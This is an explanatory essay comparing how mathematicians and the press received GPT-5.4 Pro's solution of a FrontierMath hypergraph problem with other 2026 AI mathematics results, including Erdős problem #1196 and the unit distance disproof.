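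### The GPT-5.4 story that national news covered

A national news organisation, the Indian broadcaster NDTV, did cover a mathematical success by GPT-5.4, but on a problem with a known answer. NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* is about a Tier 4 problem by Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. Naskręcki had said that he had curated the task for about 20 years, but the headline's phrase "20-Year Math Problem" makes it sound as if the problem had been open for that long. According to *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, published by Garry's List, he had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier, in an unpublished paper, and then made the problem harder for the benchmark.

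GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in one of 11 attempts and Brian's hypergraph problem in two of four. The hypergraph problem may have been easier, but only its solution was new to mathematics.

Naskręcki's story was much easier to report than Brian's. In July 2025 he had called AI "a very advanced calculator", and eight months later he announced on X that his personal singularity had happened. Reporters could quote a named expert who had changed his mind, in words that anyone could understand. Brian's comment, on a benchmark's website, was about an inefficiency in a lower-bound construction, and a reporter would have had to explain H(n) before explaining why Brian was pleased.

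Garry's List added that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of Epoch AI's open problems and that "the next frontier is still intact". This accurately described Epoch AI's own test, but the hypergraph solution soon made it out of date. Barreto and Price received wider attention only after a later solution to an Erdős problem, when Scientific American interviewed Price.

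## Its place among the AI mathematics results of early 2026

Experts' comments on most of the AI mathematics results of early 2026 suggest that the hypergraph solution belongs somewhere in the middle, though nobody seems to have ranked it directly against the others. It was probably a better result than AI's solutions to Erdős problems in January, and a lesser one than the solution to Erdős problem #1196, which Price found with the same model in April.

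### January to March

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto and Price announced their first AI solution to an Erdős problem on Christmas morning 2025. It was for #333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, but a few hours later another user of the Erdős problems website pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to #728, on when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof, and Barreto checked the solution with Aristotle, a tool made by the startup Harmonic. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had tried Gemini on 700 of the open problems, and that the model had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. According to Castelvecchi, Litt didn't find the early AI solutions to Erdős problems interesting.

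First Proof's opening round, in February, impressed people more. Entrants had a week to solve ten research questions with AI, and the models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine compared this to finishing graduate school, and Litt wrote in a blog post about the results that AI was very likely "bigger than the computer". However, only one solution had a Lean proof, according to Castelvecchi, and in May it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct. The questions also had known answers, whereas Brian and Larson had tried and failed to solve their hypergraph problem.

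The closest match to the hypergraph problem is a problem of Donald Knuth's, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*. He wanted to split the arrows of a network with m³ points into three loops, each passing through every point once. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, he had spent weeks on it before Anthropic's Claude found a construction for odd m in an hour. Knuth proved that the construction works and is one of exactly 760 of its kind, and he named his paper about it "Claude's Cycles". Ho Boon Suan then used GPT-5.3-codex, an OpenAI model for programming, to find a construction for even m from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of it that needed no human editing.

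Knuth and Brian had each worked without success on a narrow question that asks for a construction at every size. Knuth had to prove that Claude's construction works, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro proved that its own hypergraphs work.

The last result before the hypergraph announcement was GPT-5.4's solution of Naskręcki's Tier 4 problem. The model solved it once in 11 runs, in one of the ten extra runs that Epoch AI made after the scored attempt. By then, AI models had solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once, counting all runs. Naskręcki already had the answer to his problem, but he reacted much more strongly than Brian did.

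### Erdős problem #1196

Price did not know the history of problem #1196 when he gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro on what Scientific American describes as an idle Monday afternoon. He used nearly the same stock prompt as for the hypergraph problem. The Decoder reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up as a paper.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the set's smallest member gets larger. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had proved the best upper bound, about 1.399. He had proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in his doctoral thesis and then got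 stuck on this one.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, give a version of the proof in which an amount 1/(n log n) flows through each number n to smaller divisors of n. If q is a power of a prime p that divides n, the share that goes from n to n/q is log p/log n. For n = 12, a share of log 2/log 12 goes to 6, the same share goes to 3, and log 3/log 12 goes to 4. These shares add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

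The flow that reaches n from its multiples almost equals the flow that leaves it. Flow only moves from a number to one of its divisors, so whatever passes through one member of a primitive set can't pass through another. The members' scores therefore add up to no more than the total flow, apart from a small error. If every member is at least x, all of that flow must eventually drop below x, and the amount that does so is close to 1. Their total score can therefore exceed 1 by at most a constant divided by log x, which is more precise than the conjecture required.

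Within days, Terence Tao wrote in the website's forum that the proof revealed a connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, which are random walks whose next step depends only on the current position. He thought this could be a contribution "that goes well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem," The Decoder reports. Lichtman called the proof a "Book Proof" on X, after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). He also compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention", Castelvecchi reports.

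This praise was for the idea. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw text was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Tao was more reserved. He told the magazine that the people who had looked at the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", that it may have been easier than expected, and that the long-term significance was still open. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", a more favorable judgment than he had given before.

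In their May paper, Alexeev, Tao, Lichtman, Price, Barreto and three colleagues use the method to settle three more open questions. These include another conjecture from 1966, #1217, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, which the eight say people had long seen as a "master theorem" for the area. They also use the method to give a shorter proof of the conjecture from Lichtman's thesis.

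The paper is unusually clear about who did what. An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of #1196, and a similar run produced the one for #1217. For the thesis conjecture, people supplied the downward chain and suggested two of the lemmas. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs. They describe the model's part in the acknowledgments but do not list it as an author. Barreto and Price became co-authors of a paper on #1196, as Brian had said they could for the hypergraph problem.

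### Comparing the two solutions

The same model and the same two people were behind both results, which makes the difference in reception easier to examine.

| Criterion | Hypergraph problem | Erdős #1196 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the question | 2019 | 1966 |
| Earlier human effort | Serious attempts by 5–10 people | Decades of partial results, the latest by Lichtman |
| Gap between the known bound and the truth | Factor of 1.386 | Factor of 1.399 |
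| Novelty of the method | Brian had wondered about it, but it seemed hard to work out | Apparently new to the study of primitive sets |
| Human role | One prompt for the benchmark task, a further question for the full conjecture | One prompt for the proof, then experts to make it readable |
| Checking | Brian, Epoch AI's program and a Lean proof of the lower bounds | Specialists in the field and a Lean proof |
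| Consequences by late 2026 | No published follow-up | Three more open questions settled, and a new proof of a known theorem |

Surprisingly, the two problems match in the third row. Before the AI solutions, each had a proved bound that was off by a factor of about 1.4, and GPT-5.4 Pro closed the gap completely in both cases. The size of the improvement therefore can't explain why Tao commented on one result and not the other.

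The methods are also similar. Alexeev and colleagues describe their arguments as generalisations of those in Lubell's 1966 proof, the apparent source of the name "Lubell frames". If one starts with a product of N different primes and repeatedly divides out one of the remaining primes at random, the chance of passing through any particular divisor with k prime factors is 1/C(N, k). The weights in the Lubell frames are reciprocals of the same kind. The similarity may be a coincidence, since other people drew both comparisons with Lubell afterwards, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro was good at a certain kind of averaging argument that both problems happened to need.

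Age and fame explain part of the difference. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi are among the best-known names in combinatorial number theory, and a problem that stood for 60 years makes an easy headline. The question is also easier to state, since most people understand what it means for one number to divide another.

The amateur's story helped attract press coverage, but it explains less than it seems to, because Price and Barreto had the same story in March. Scientific American was just the first to tell it at length. The story can't explain how mathematicians reacted, because the same pair had also solved #728, and that result didn't interest Litt.

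The experts seem to have cared most about the method. Lichtman had spent years on primitive sets and could see at once that nobody in the field had tried this one. Brian, by contrast, recognised the approach in the hypergraph solution as one he had considered himself. Reactions like Lichtman's make better news, because they show that a whole field missed an idea.

The audience for each result also mattered. Price posted his solution on a website where Tao and other number theorists were already talking to hobbyists, and within weeks they had shortened the proof and started applying it elsewhere. The hypergraph solution went to Epoch AI and to Brian. A few specialists in extremal combinatorics might have found further uses for the construction if they had been following it, so the lack of reported uses doesn't show that there are none.

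The solution of #1196 has clearly had greater consequences, though. Within a month it had led to new theorems that people in the field had wanted, whereas the hypergraph solution has so far settled only the original problem.

### Surveys and lists

The main surveys of AI mathematics from the period omit the hypergraph result. How much the omission reflects the result's importance depends on each survey's subject.

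The August article by Quanta Magazine follows Barreto and Price from their mistake over #333 to the paper on #1196 without mentioning it. But that article is about Erdős problems, and Brian's isn't one. The same goes for Physics World in May, which covers #1196 and the unit distance conjecture. (It is not a very careful guide to either the problem or the people. It calls primitive sets "prime sets" and places Price in the US, while Castelvecchi places him in southwest England.)

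Castelvecchi's feature in *Nature*, also from May, is a general survey, so its omission of the hypergraph result is more significant. It describes the solution to #1196 as a rare one that software could translate into Lean and certify automatically, and says that Barreto had Math Inc's software do this. Math Inc had already produced *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* in March, for another solution that Barreto and Price had prompted.

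Quanta Magazine's April survey left the result out, possibly because Epoch AI had announced it only weeks earlier. The problem's small size can't be the only reason, because one of the survey's main examples is a question about an optimisation algorithm that Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, solved with ChatGPT in 2025. Ryu said of it, "I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution", and Brian gave the same number for the people who knew his problem well. But Ryu's question dated from 1983, and he could describe three days of working with the model, keeping the correct steps and feeding them back, whereas Brian had only read a finished solution.

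Human Progress did include the result, through its reprint from Epoch AI. Epoch AI soon had a better example, the unit distance problem, which it cited in July when explaining why it was tracking AI mathematics. In September it wrote that the first "unequivocal 'wow' moment" for AI in mathematics had come on an Erdős problem. By then its account of the field no longer included the hypergraph result, the first solution on its own benchmark.

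### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs, and Erdős thought that for large n no arrangement could give many more than a grid with carefully chosen spacing. The model built a lattice in a higher dimension and projected it onto the plane, which gives more pairs.

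This proof changed the standard by which people judged AI mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described earlier AI results in mathematics as "loudly reported but less impressive". Those results include #1196, which the magazine had celebrated a month earlier.

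In the same article Litt calls the disproof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". He had discussed Epoch AI's benchmark on its podcast in January and later joined its editorial board, so he presumably knew about the hypergraph solution when he said this. His remark is the closest thing to a verdict on that solution from a mathematician other than Brian, and it is not favourable. His standard is very high, since it also excludes #1196.

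Mathematicians had raised similar objections to the smaller results before the unit distance result. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that if the experts who studied the solution had spent the same time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. She also noticed that the model had not credited similar ideas in the literature. Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had tried and missed something, but he guessed that such cases would not turn out to be rare.

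### Later solutions on Epoch AI's benchmark

AI soon solved problems with higher ratings than Brian's. One, which David Roe contributed, is to describe explicitly, by generators and relations, the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers, a number system based on divisibility by 2. This group encodes all the finite extensions of that system. Mathematicians had such a description for every odd prime but not for 2. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* rates the problem a "solid result" and reports that Roe got an answer from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June that passed the verifier. David Turturean got another from GPT-5.5 Pro two weeks later.

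Roe and Turturean still needed a proof after the answer passed the verifier. Fable had become unavailable, so they worked on one with GPT-5.5 Pro. By 28 July, seven weeks after the first correct-looking answer, Epoch AI had marked the problem as solved. High Learning Rate's *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) counted it that day as the benchmark's second AI-assisted result. The hypergraph solution had come with a proof from the start, which made Brian's job much easier.

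Two more followed in August. On the 11th, Epoch AI recorded a solution to the problem about the Mathieu group M23, its original example of a "major advance". It credited humans because one of the authors had said it would be practically impossible to sharply separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI has had a separate label for such mixed cases since September, and now suggests that anyone who has to choose between human and AI should count the problem as solved by AI.

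The next day it provisionally marked a problem about Hadamard matrices as solved by AI. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places, and nobody had known whether one with 668 rows existed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced one on X, along with matrices for every other unresolved size up to 2,000. He described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that some colleagues were annoyed by mathematics presented as a single post, but he found it "pretty cool" himself.

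Compared with these results, the hypergraph solution looks like an early and easy entry on the list. Within five months, solutions had advanced from the benchmark's lowest category to its third, although the M23 solution needed considerable human direction.

### The results of autumn 2026

In April, Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were like jumping robots, which could sometimes get to the top of a six-foot wall that a person couldn't climb but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". The hypergraph problem is a good example of such a wall, though Tao's comparison was out of date within the year.

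On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Brian's problem would have been too recent to meet that criterion. The blogger Zvi quoted Litt's assessment, "It's a big deal," in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced a much larger release of 722 papers on 372 open problems, from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. This is not much more than the 110 minutes GPT-5.4 Pro had spent on #1196, so most of the difference presumably came from a better model.

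Proofs had also become much longer. In May, Castelvecchi wrote that models could manage three or four pages at most, an underestimate, since GPT-5.4 Pro had already written 14 pages on Knuth's problem. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told him that models could not write a hundred-page proof. One of the October papers is 199 pages long and proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out.

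On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Brian's problem would be far down any such ranking, because hardly anyone besides him, Larson and two students had written about H(n).
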